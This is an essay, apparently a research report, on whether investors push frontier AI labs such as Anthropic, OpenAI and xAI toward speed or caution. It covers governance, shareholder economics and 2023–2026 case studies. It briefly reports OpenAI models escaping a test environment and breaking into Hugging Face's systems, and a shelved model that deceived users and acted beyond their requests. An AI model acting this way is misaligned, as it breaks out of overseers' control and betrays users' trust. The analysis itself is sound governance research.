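Critics can point to several labs where, as the sums invested grew, the people in charge changed the rules or the rules proved weaker than they looked. OpenAI limited investors' returns, then removed the limits when it needed far more of their money. Its board dismissed a chief executive and had to reinstate him within a week. xAI dropped its public purpose while raising its first $6 billion. Anthropic promoted its trust for three years, then gave its founders a majority of the general vote just before the largest share sale in history.

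The ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's is a similar warning from outside AI. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought it in 2000, an independent board kept authority over its social mission. In 2021 that board backed a decision to stop selling ice cream in Israeli settlements, and American states pulled nearly $1 billion of pension money out of Unilever. Because Unilever owned the assets, it could then sell the Israeli business to a local company over the board's objections, and it did.

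Fried, one of Fortune's interviewees, draws the opposite lesson from Ben & Jerry's. He thinks its board had too much power, because its members could do great damage to Unilever and nobody could easily remove them. The same objection applies to Anthropic's trustees. They choose their own successors, and neither the public nor the shareholders can vote them out if their judgment is poor. Frazier calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

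Defenders reply that the fair comparison is with ordinary companies, which have no such arrangements. At most listed companies, shareholders angry about a delayed product could replace the board, sometimes at a single annual meeting, but at Anthropic and OpenAI they can't. Founder control alone is common. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter indicating that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. It is rare, though, for a body with no claim on profits to choose most of the directors.

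Some of the history also goes against the critics. OpenAI wanted to end its nonprofit's control in 2024 but failed, even though billions of dollars depended on the outcome. Aprill thinks the final settlement protects the mission better than the earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have handed out grants. Anthropic's listing made it harder for investors to interfere, although going public usually makes it easier.

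On balance, the defenders are right that outside shareholders in these two labs have very little legal power to punish a cautious decision. But every protection described here leaves a decision to particular people, who still need money, chips and staff. Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee is publicly known to have blocked a release that management wanted, so nobody can yet say how either would act if a delay were very expensive.

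### Who protects a lab from its founders?

Investors are usually the ones who remove a reckless founder, so a legal structure that denies them control has to give someone else the power to do it.

| | Can investors replace the board? | Who could dismiss the chief executive? | Who outside management could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No, while the founders vote together | The board, most of whose seats the trust fills | The board |
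| OpenAI | No | The board, all of whose seats the Foundation fills | The Foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| xAI, within SpaceX | No | In practice, only Musk himself | Nobody publicly known |

Anthropic has given the job to the trust, but the founders influence how the trust works. They helped choose the first trustees. The trustees must also notify the board's nominating committee before appointing a new trustee, and Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Nasdaq normally expects the committee to consist of independent directors. Amodei can serve because the trust, which is the safeguard against the founders, has enough power over the board to make Anthropic a "controlled company", and this exempts it from the requirement.

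The founders can't simply use their 50.1% to dissolve the trust, because a change to the charter normally has to start with the board, and the trust elects most of the board. But they don't need to dissolve it as long as the trustees are reluctant to confront them. If the trustees dismissed Dario Amodei over a release, they would have to expect the other founders and much of the staff to threaten to leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. If he is right, the trust will have the most power after the founders it was best placed to restrain have gone.

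OpenAI has the clearer legal check on its chief executive. Altman has no special votes, and the safety committee can block a model's release without dismissing him. Telling OpenAI to wait two months for more tests would be far less likely to provoke a revolt than dismissing Altman, as the board did in 2023. But the committee belongs to the Foundation, and Altman sits on the Foundation's board as well as the company's. The committee's authority depends on Kolter and a few colleagues being willing to use it against someone they work with.

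## Do investors have reason to want safety?

The charters of Anthropic and OpenAI make it hard for outside shareholders to punish a cautious board. Shareholders have some reason to want caution anyway, because an accident could destroy the value of their shares. But they can lose only that value, and the worst accidents would do far greater harm to other people.

### What a delay costs and saves

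Suppose a hypothetical lab worth $100 billion has a new model ready. Six more months of testing would cost it $4 billion, mostly in business lost to a rival, and would cut the chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%. Such a disaster would wipe out the lab and cost society $1,000 billion.

Delaying the release would cost the lab's shareholders $4 billion for certain. It would also spare them a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, an expected loss of $1 billion. On average, they are therefore $3 billion better off if the lab releases the model now. Society would avoid a 1% chance of losing $1,000 billion, an expected loss of $10 billion, so it should want the delay. Even careful, well-informed shareholders could oppose it, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

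This result comes from limited liability, the rule that shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts themselves. If courts ordered this lab to pay for the whole disaster, they could take at most the $100 billion it was worth. The victims, their insurers and taxpayers would bear at least $900 billion of the cost. If shareholders had to pay the full bill, the delay would save them at least $10 billion on average, and they would want it too.

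Few people would buy shares in any large company without limited liability, because they could lose their homes in a single lawsuit. But limited liability also means that once the damage exceeds the company's value, shareholders have no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. If a company is worth $100 billion, its shareholders lose at most $100 billion, whether a disaster does $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion.

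A more valuable lab would not necessarily be more careful. If the lab were worth $200 billion and the delay cost it $8 billion, shareholders would still lose four times as much from waiting as they gained. To break even for them, the delay would have to reduce the risk of disaster by four percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for society, which would still lose $1,000 billion in a disaster.

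In practice nobody can measure a fall from 2% to 1%, while the lost $4 billion would show up in the accounts within months. Estimates of the danger also vary widely. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. An investor who thinks the chance is close to zero will see only the cost of waiting. One who agrees with Hubinger has a strong reason for caution, but it is mostly personal rather than financial, because the investor would die too.

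### An investor that owns more than the lab

Now suppose that a large fund owns 5% of the lab and would lose another $20 billion on its other investments in a disaster. That loss is plausible because a $2 trillion fund would lose that much if its portfolio fell by 1%. The fund's share of the delay's cost is $0.2 billion. In return, it avoids a 1% chance of losing $25 billion in total, an expected loss of $0.25 billion, so it should favour the delay.

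If the fund also owns 5% of the rival that picks up the lost business, the delay costs it almost nothing, because its shares in the rival gain roughly what its shares in the delayed company lose.

| Investor | Share of the delay's cost | Expected saving | Better off with the delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the lab's shareholders together | $4 billion | $1 billion | No |
| Fund with 5% of the lab and $20 billion at risk elsewhere | $0.2 billion | $0.25 billion | Yes, narrowly |
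| The same fund with only 1% of the lab | $0.04 billion | $0.21 billion | Yes, clearly |
| The first fund with 5% of the rival as well | About zero | $0.25 billion | Yes, clearly |

The fund with 1% of the lab has a much stronger reason to want the delay than the fund with 5%, but it has less say. In general, the investors with the strongest financial reasons to want caution are those whose stake in the lab is small compared with their other holdings.

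The fund's result depends on what else it owns. If it also holds shares in chip makers and data centres, a slower lab may buy less from them, and only $0.05 billion of such losses would cancel the first fund's gain. Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) cites a survey of 800 institutional investors, 96% of whom were actively investing in AI, including in chips, cloud computing and energy production. A typical large fund would therefore lose more from an industry-wide slowdown than its shares in the labs alone would indicate.

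### What research on common ownership has found

Common ownership, in which the same investor holds shares in several competing companies, has become normal in the United States. *Common Ownership and Hedge Fund Activism* (Goshen and Levit, 2025) describes how a few large institutions have replaced individual savers since the 1980s and now own large blocks of nearly every listed company. In theory this changes what companies do, because an owner of two competitors considers the harm that one does to the other.

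The best-known evidence comes from airlines. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu compared ticket prices on American routes as the overlap between airlines' shareholders changed. They estimated that prices were about 3–7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. If that is right, common owners soften competition, though this hurts passengers.

Other economists dispute the finding. Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone re-examined the airline data and concluded that the link came from the airlines' market shares, which are part of the usual measure of common ownership, and not from who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson found that breakfast cereal companies set prices as if they cared only about their own profits.

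Critics also ask how a fund that owns a few percent of each airline could raise fares, since it doesn't set them. One answer is that the fund doesn't have to do anything, because managers whose largest shareholders gain nothing from a price war may compete less hard, especially if their pay depends little on beating rivals. Schmalz and three other economists found that managers' pay was less sensitive to performance in industries with more common ownership, which fits this explanation but doesn't settle the dispute.

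A related idea concerns "universal owners", investors so diversified that they own a slice of almost the whole economy. Selling a company's shares doesn't protect them from the damage it does to the other companies they own. *Controlling Externalities*, by Dharmapala and Khanna, describes a fast-growing body of scholarship arguing that index funds are coming to resemble universal owners and so have reason to consider the harm one firm does to another. Interest in the idea has grown partly because regulation and lawsuits seem not to make companies pay for enough of the harm they do.

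Schmalz is sceptical of this more hopeful theory. *Common and Universal Ownership* (Schmalz, 2023) points out that the largest fund managers own all kinds of listed companies, but not consumers, workers, the environment or private farmers in Pakistan. This seriously weakens the hope that diversified investors will prevent an AI disaster. If an engineered disease killed a million people in poor countries, most of the harm would never appear in share prices.

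Universal ownership therefore probably makes investors somewhat more careful about disasters that would damage the whole economy. It has much less effect on how careful they are about disasters that would kill people but leave companies intact.

### Would it work for AI labs?

The labs share investors, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX. Anthropic completed its listing in November 2026 and SpaceX is public too, so index funds can now own both alongside Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon. But the airline theory assumes that managers slow down when shareholders stop pushing them. Founders run the main AI startups, and several of them think that whoever builds the most powerful systems first will shape the future, so they would probably keep racing even without pressure from shareholders.

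Common owners might not want more spending on every kind of safety either. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market in which one company sells a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency pays for the mistake. The model's maker decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each agency over the fee. Each agency can add its own safety training before it competes for customers.

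The maker benefits from spending on safety because agencies will pay more for a safer model. But it has to share the gain with them, so it may spend less than would maximize the industry's profits. The agencies generally spend more than that, since each can use a safer chatbot to cut its costs and take customers from the others.

Tsoy doesn't discuss shareholders, but an investor that owned the whole industry would want the level of safety spending that maximises the industry's total profits. In Tsoy's model, that investor would often press the maker to spend more on safety and the agencies to spend less. This is mildly encouraging for labs, which are in the maker's position. However, the model covers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, and Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophes.

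*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* considers a more ambitious idea, that a very broad public would invest in the companies that build human-level AI. If everyone who could be harmed owned shares, shareholders' interests would be closer to society's. One commenter on the proposal thought it could work only if regulators made the companies spend most of the investment on safety research and existing owners gave up much of their stake. Without some such change, billions of people would own too little to have any influence.

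### Antitrust law and small shareholdings

The worked example assumed that a delay would cut the overall chance of a disaster. If the rival releases an equally dangerous model and takes the customers, the delay mostly moves the danger from one company to another. A fund that owns shares in both companies would want both to delay.

A fund with stakes in two competing AI labs could get into legal trouble by asking both to wait. American antitrust law generally prohibits agreements between competitors to hold back output, and a shareholder who arranges one may be as exposed as the companies themselves. In 2024 a group of states led by Texas sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, alleging that they had used their stakes in competing coal companies to reduce coal production. The firms denied it, but in August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed. A fund's lawyers would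 notice that asking two AI labs to slow down resembles the conduct alleged in that case.

Labs have a similar worry about cooperating directly. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter them from testing each other's models, sharing information about accidents or agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain which kinds of safety cooperation the law permits. Felstead proposes new guidance and legal safe harbours based on existing laws for joint research.

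The objection to common owners is a serious one, because a fund that can persuade two labs to delay for safety could also persuade them to raise prices, and would profit from it. It would be less risky for an investor to set the same condition for each lab separately, such as finishing outside tests before a release, and let each decide its own timetable. That would still slow some releases, but it would look much less like a cartel.

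Small shareholders also lack the power to insist on safety. Anthropic's founders can outvote every other shareholder, the OpenAI Foundation chooses OpenAI's board, and Musk chooses SpaceX's. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, now sees investors as largely sidelined, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. Each investor also has reason to leave campaigning to others, because a fund that campaigns at a lab pays the full cost but gets only a small share of the benefit.

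### When safety pays

Investors' interests are much closer to society's when an accident is small enough for the lab to survive, because the lab then pays for more of the damage itself. In the worked example, shareholders needed another $3 billion of benefit to justify the delay. Suppose a lesser failure would cost the lab $30 billion in compensation and lost customers. Shareholders would get the extra $3 billion if the additional tests also cut the chance of such a failure from 20% to 10%.

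Companies that buy AI have good reason to demand reliability, since an AI agent with access to their systems can do more damage than a chatbot. Rolfes, an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, sees "rogue AI" mainly as an operational risk that grows as agents gain autonomy. He expects it to affect investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower adoption and lost trust among business customers.

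*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing, compared with 38 in SpaceX's. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) notes that Anthropic told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that a serious accident at any frontier lab could hurt the company, even if its own models did not cause it.

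That last warning gives investors in one lab a reason to care about safety at the others. After a disaster at a rival, governments might restrict every lab and customers might lose trust in all of them. Shareholders in a careful lab should therefore want strict rules for the whole industry, particularly rules their lab already meets.

Still, the risk section of a prospectus covers what investors could lose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public. In the worked example, the investor prospectus would describe the $100 billion and the public one would describe the $1,000 billion.

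Insurance could help close that gap, because an insurer that has to pay for accidents will charge a careless lab more or refuse to cover it. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that a catastrophe could exceed both insurers' ability to pay and their ability to assess the risk. An insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion has no more reason than a shareholder to worry about losses above that amount. Anthropic also warned in the filing that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position.

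Regulation is probably the strongest of these commercial reasons, since a fine or a ban can cost shareholders money before anyone is hurt. If every lab has to do the same safety tests, regulation also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of adopting them first. Investors can't impose such rules themselves, but they can stop opposing them.

### What pushes investors towards speed

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. Labs have to earn a profit on their share, so they have to keep customers from moving to competitors or to cheaper models that anyone can download. High valuations add to the pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Mills that he doesn't think labs can scale AI up safely and that they should stop putting so much computing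 power into improving their models. Others she cites, including President Trump, think the threat of civil or criminal liability will keep companies careful, which may be true for accidents a lab can pay for.

A short holding period further weakens an investor's interest in safety. Venture funds usually have to return their clients' money within about ten years, and a fund that invests late may hope to sell within two. If a disaster is equally likely in any of the next ten years, a fund that sells after two faces only a fifth of the ten-year risk. It could still bear most of the cost of a delay that lowered the lab's value at the time of the sale.

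In an ideal market this would not matter, because buyers who saw the danger would pay less for the shares. Angelo Calvello, a consultant and pension fund trustee, argues in Institutional Investor's *AI Diligence Question Every Asset Owner Should Be Asking* that investors do not yet price this risk at all. He cites an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's own safety staff did not notice until afterwards, so an outside investor had little chance of foreseeing it. When investors hesitated over OpenAI's funding round that autumn, they reportedly objected to its price and the company's need for cash.

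### Attaching safety conditions to money

Calvello wants pension funds to ask three questions of the private funds that invest for them: who outside a company can verify its safety controls, how quickly the fund would learn that a control had failed, and whether anyone has ever used the authority to halt a release. Lenders routinely write such protections into contracts as covenants, which are promises that trigger a penalty if the borrower breaks them. But he says no standard covenant exists for an AI system that does something its developers didn't intend.

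Rosenbacke and colleagues go further and want labs to name the person responsible for each important decision and to give an outside supervisor the power to stop large training runs and risky releases. A common pool would pay the supervisors, so that no lab could punish its supervisor by cutting off the money. Funds, insurers, cloud providers and customers would make supervision "a condition of money, cover, and compute". Three of the paper's authors work on tools for reviewing decisions in this way, so they have a stake in the idea.

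They admit that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that a lab facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work elsewhere. They suggest that the stops take effect only after a set number of labs have agreed, so that the first to sign doesn't fall behind the others. This partly addresses the pressure to race, although labs would need to design such an agreement carefully to comply with antitrust law.

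The simplest contract would use conditional funding, which investors already know. Google and Amazon have made billions of dollars in funding for Anthropic depend on revenue or computing capacity. An investor could instead promise to pay a portion of its funding once outside evaluators have finished testing a model and someone independent has the power to stop its release. The payment should not depend on the lab reporting no accidents, because that would reward the lab for hiding them.

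No frontier lab's funding contract is publicly known to contain a condition like this, though one could exist, since companies redact many of their terms. The closest precedent is the joint board through which Microsoft and OpenAI once approved releases of their most capable models. That board came from a partnership between two AI developers, not from a financial investor's demand.

Investors have adopted weaker versions for listed companies. According to Majority Action, the British asset manager L&G asks companies to name a board member or committee responsible for AI risk. L&G and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's oil fund, also expect independent assessments and audits. A company can ignore these published expectations without losing its funding.

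A few pension funds have said when they might vote against directors. The San Francisco and Vermont funds will consider doing so after poor oversight of AI has harmed shareholders. Railpen, which manages pensions for British railway workers, will consider it when weak governance comes with "egregious social impact". In the worked example, the American funds would act on the lab's $100 billion loss, while Railpen would also count the harm to everyone else. Railpen describes itself as a universal owner with a duty to consider the stability of the whole economy.

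The largest American investors have done much less. Majority Action found in February 2026 that none of the 25 biggest US asset managers or the 25 biggest US public pension funds mentioned AI in their voting policies. It blames narrow readings of their legal duty to clients, political attacks on socially minded investing and the lack of federal AI law. *Universal Ownership*, by Universal Asset Owners, says the evidence on whether investor engagement changes companies at scale is mixed.

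Shareholder votes on AI have so far been mostly symbolic. American shareholders voted on 18 AI proposals in 2025, and five won more than 30% support from independent shareholders. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* reports that such proposals have not yet succeeded, although they attract nearly twice the support of comparable environmental and social proposals.

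Much of this work also concerns other risks or other companies. CalSTRS, the large pension fund for California teachers, asked 18 companies about AI's effects on their workers. Federated Hermes focuses on business software companies, partly because smaller companies give it better access to management. These are sensible choices for investors with limited influence, but they result in little engagement with the labs themselves.

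Investor interest is growing from a low base. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on six roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, most of whom deal with listed companies. PRI, a UN-backed network for responsible investment, noticed that few investors came to a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva.

OpenAI's autumn funding round was probably investors' best recent chance to ask for a safety condition, because the company needed money and they were hesitant to invest. No published account of the round mentions such a condition.

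## Have investors changed what labs do about safety?

Investors can change what a lab does by pressing its managers directly, without writing a safety condition into a contract. Managers may also guess what investors want and act before anyone asks, or accept money only from people who already agree with them.

Direct pressure from investors usually leaves some record, such as a contract term, a threat or a phone call that several people remember. Showing that it worked also requires evidence that the lab then changed course in a way its leaders weren't already planning. There is much less evidence when a lab anticipates what investors want and acts before they ask. Internal documents would be the best source, and without them outsiders can only check whether a lab becomes less cautious when it is about to ask for money. If a lab has chosen agreeable investors, there may be no conflict to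 find. The evidence is then in which investors the lab turned away and what terms the others accepted, and one can infer little about investors' power from their silence about a safety decision.

Rosenbacke and colleagues argued in October 2026 that the capital behind the labs "bets on speed" and will not let them slow down. If they are right, the record should show labs having trouble with their investors after holding back a model or a training run.

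### Sam Altman's return to OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had promised OpenAI about $13 billion by then, but Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, heard of the decision only minutes before the public did. Neither Microsoft nor any other investor had a vote on the board.

Investors had other ways to apply pressure. Over the weekend, Microsoft, Thrive Capital and others urged the directors to take Altman back, and Reuters reported that some investors were looking into suing the board. Semafor reported that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion investment and that much of it came as cloud computing, so the company could hardly operate without Microsoft's goodwill. When talks broke down on Sunday night, Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's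 president, would lead a new AI group at Microsoft. Microsoft then said OpenAI's other employees could follow them. Nearly all of them threatened to, and on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back.

Thrive had also been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Many employees stood to make a lot of money from the sale, which looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

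Investors clearly pushed for Altman's return, but how much they mattered is less clear. Many employees were loyal to him, and the directors explained themselves so poorly that much of the staff might have rebelled without investor pressure. But Microsoft, one of the world's richest companies, had offered everyone a job, which made the employees' threat to resign far more believable. The offer probably shortened the crisis and may have decided its outcome.

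It is less clear that investors overturned a decision about safety, since the independent review attributed the episode to a breakdown in trust. But investors helped remove directors who had been willing to dismiss the chief executive, and later directors know what happened to them. Six months later Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He blamed the company's leadership, and no investor is known to have asked for the change he described.

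### Money that depended on OpenAI's restructuring

The best-documented direct pressure came in OpenAI's next two funding rounds. In October 2024 it raised $6.6 billion at a post-money valuation of $157 billion. The investors bought convertible notes that, according to press reports, would become ordinary debt if OpenAI had not restructured within two years. The investors also wanted OpenAI to remove the limit on their returns.

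SoftBank set a tighter deadline. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, and it told its shareholders that the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year. The $20 billion at risk was about one and a half times OpenAI's 2025 revenue.

OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, two months before the investors' deadline, and removed the limits on returns. OpenAI's leaders also wanted this change. They had been discussing a simpler structure before the 2024 round closed, because the limits made it harder to raise large sums. The investors' terms may only have set a date for something management already planned.

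SoftBank paid in full even though OpenAI's nonprofit stayed in control. SoftBank apparently cared more about receiving ordinary shares with uncapped returns than about who appointed the company's directors.

The deadline may even have helped the attorneys general of Delaware and California. OpenAI could lose $20 billion if its talks with them ran past the deadline, so it had a strong reason to accept their conditions, including those on safety. SoftBank surely did not intend this, and nobody outside the talks can confirm that it happened. But the investors' known conditions concerned money and structure, and the new safety rules came from state officials.

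Removing the limits on returns probably made investors more willing to take risks. Under the old rules, an investor who had reached the limit gained nothing more if OpenAI became more profitable. Without a limit, a small chance of enormous success is worth more to shareholders, while the most they can lose is unchanged.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic risked losing business over a safety policy. The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that stops military contractors from using a company's products in their defence work.

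Some investors then tried to calm the dispute. Reuters reported in early March, citing unnamed people, that Amodei had discussed it with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and that the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq had been in touch with Anthropic's executives. Some investors also contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. They reportedly wanted a settlement, but it isn't public whether any of them asked Anthropic to give up either limit.

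Anthropic softened its tone but kept its position. Amodei apologised for a leaked message criticising the administration and OpenAI, and on 9 March the company sued. He may have apologised because investors were worried, or because Anthropic hoped to reach a deal with the government. Microsoft, which had agreed in 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, filed a court brief supporting the company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said they would keep offering Claude to customers for work unrelated to defence.

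Investors kept backing Anthropic during the dispute. In May they put in $65 billion at more than twice February's valuation, while the case was still before the courts. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic went public a few days later.

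Anthropic's investors stayed when it kept a policy that lost it business, but the policy may not have cost much. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million, about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. The contractors' business was worth more, but the publicity also brought in customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. Investors who accepted this dispute might react differently to a policy that cost a tenth of revenue.

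### xAI's backers and the Grok images

xAI announced its $20 billion round on 6 January 2026, while users of X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including around 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom and California's attorney general opened investigations. X first restricted image generation to paying users and then, in the middle of January, said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

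No investor named in the round is known to have criticised xAI publicly or made its investment conditional on a fix. They may have complained in private. Their public silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had been negotiating for weeks and had probably committed to invest before the images spread widely.

Tesla and the Saudi company Humain are better tests, because both announced their investments after the scandal had become international news. Tesla agreed in mid-January to invest $2 billion, and Humain's $3 billion followed in February. But neither is a typical investor, since Musk runs Tesla and Humain was planning a data centre with xAI. Their decisions show only that the scandal didn't stop two companies that had other reasons to back Musk.

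The simplest explanation for why X changed Grok is government pressure, since the restrictions followed threats of bans and fines. If the investors had any effect, it came earlier, when they gave Musk money on terms that left him free to run xAI as he liked. Many had backed him before and knew how he ran his companies. It therefore seems more likely that Musk chose investors who would go along with him than that they pressured him, which would also explain why there was no visible argument.

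### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

On 24 February 2026, twelve days after announcing its $30 billion round, Anthropic replaced the policy under which it had promised to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. Under the new policy, it would consider a delay mainly when it was ahead of its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping while others carried on.

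No investor is known to have asked the lab to drop its promise to stop, but managers could have anticipated what investors wanted. A company that has just sold shares at a valuation of $380 billion has a lot to lose from such a promise. The lab dropped it after the sale, which is weak evidence against investor influence, because a lab trying to please new investors would more likely have done so before they paid, though it could have told them privately. Kaplan's reason would also make sense for a lab that had competitors but no investors.

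Labs with quite different owners have loosened their safety rules in similar ways. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Several companies also judge a risk by comparing it with what competitors' models already make possible, which could let standards fall across the industry. This suggests that competition did more to loosen the rules than any particular investor did, but labs compete partly for investors' money, so the two influences are hard to separate.

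### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI was seeking funding in September 2026 when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Hilotin's *OpenAI targets mind-boggling $1.2 trillion valuation in shock new funding talks* described the talks by 16 September, and the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model.

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, gave two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception, and it would go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI gave up a product it could have sold, and Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had expected the model to be a major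 improvement, especially on tasks done without human help.

This is the opposite of what we would expect if OpenAI were anticipating investors' reactions. The bad news came about two weeks into its talks with them. OpenAI didn't entirely choose the timing, since it confirmed the decision only after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, but it did choose to withhold a model it could have released.

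Investors did not visibly punish OpenAI at first for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Two days later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a higher valuation than in the earlier talks, though investors had not agreed to that valuation. The round later shrank, but the cancelled model was not among investors' reported objections. The cancellation could still have contributed indirectly, because OpenAI's revenue was flat in October and November, when it would have been selling the model.

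OpenAI also had commercial reasons to cancel. Few businesses want an agent that deceives them or opens apps without permission, and OpenAI was still dealing with July's break-in at Hugging Face. It had also launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the cancellation, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. A lab with nothing else to sell might have found the decision much harder.

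### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require better alignment and security before training its next generation of models, so it moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that no incident had prompted this.

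Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic could extend its training delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company had also moved dozens of technical staff, mainly from teams that build its models, to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Shareholders might care more about the release halt than about the training delay, since it affects products closer to sale.

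The delay went further than Anthropic had told investors to expect. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), called for the industry to improve its models more slowly. But Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own, and that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If he read it correctly, the company presented itself to investors as less cautious than it turned out to be, which is mild evidence that managers anticipated what investors wanted to hear.

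The timing also fits that explanation, since Anthropic announced a costly-sounding decision once it had the investors' money. But the word "recently" leaves unclear whether it had decided before the listing or only in late November. If Anthropic waited until the shares were sold to announce the decision, investors influenced when it did so, but apparently not the decision itself.

The most visible pressure on Anthropic to slow down came from safety advocates. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. Days before the listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day of the listing more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. A company whose staff care about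 AI risk has to take such criticism seriously, whoever owns its shares. Amodei also had a political motive, since he was asking lawmakers to regulate the industry and could argue more convincingly if Anthropic acted first.

### How the market responded

Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, but they had been rising already and the market had other news.

| Date (2026) | Anthropic's shares | Other news |
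|---|---|---|
| 19 November | Listed at $83 | |
| Week of 23 November | Fell as low as $73.85 | Technology shares had been falling for weeks |
| 27 November | Rose 10.98% | Nasdaq Composite up 2.31% |
| 30 November, at the open | Rose about 7% | Amodei's essay; rumours about revenue and encryption |
| 30 November, at the close | Rose 15.86% to $106.45 | Nasdaq up 1.45%; storage and memory shares up sharply |
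| 1 December, during trading | Rose about 3% to around $110 | The investment bank Baird recommended buying |

EconoTimes reported the gains in *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026), and AiSeek reported the closing price in *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). Anthropic has about 13.2 billion shares in issue, so its market value rose by roughly $190 billion in a day.

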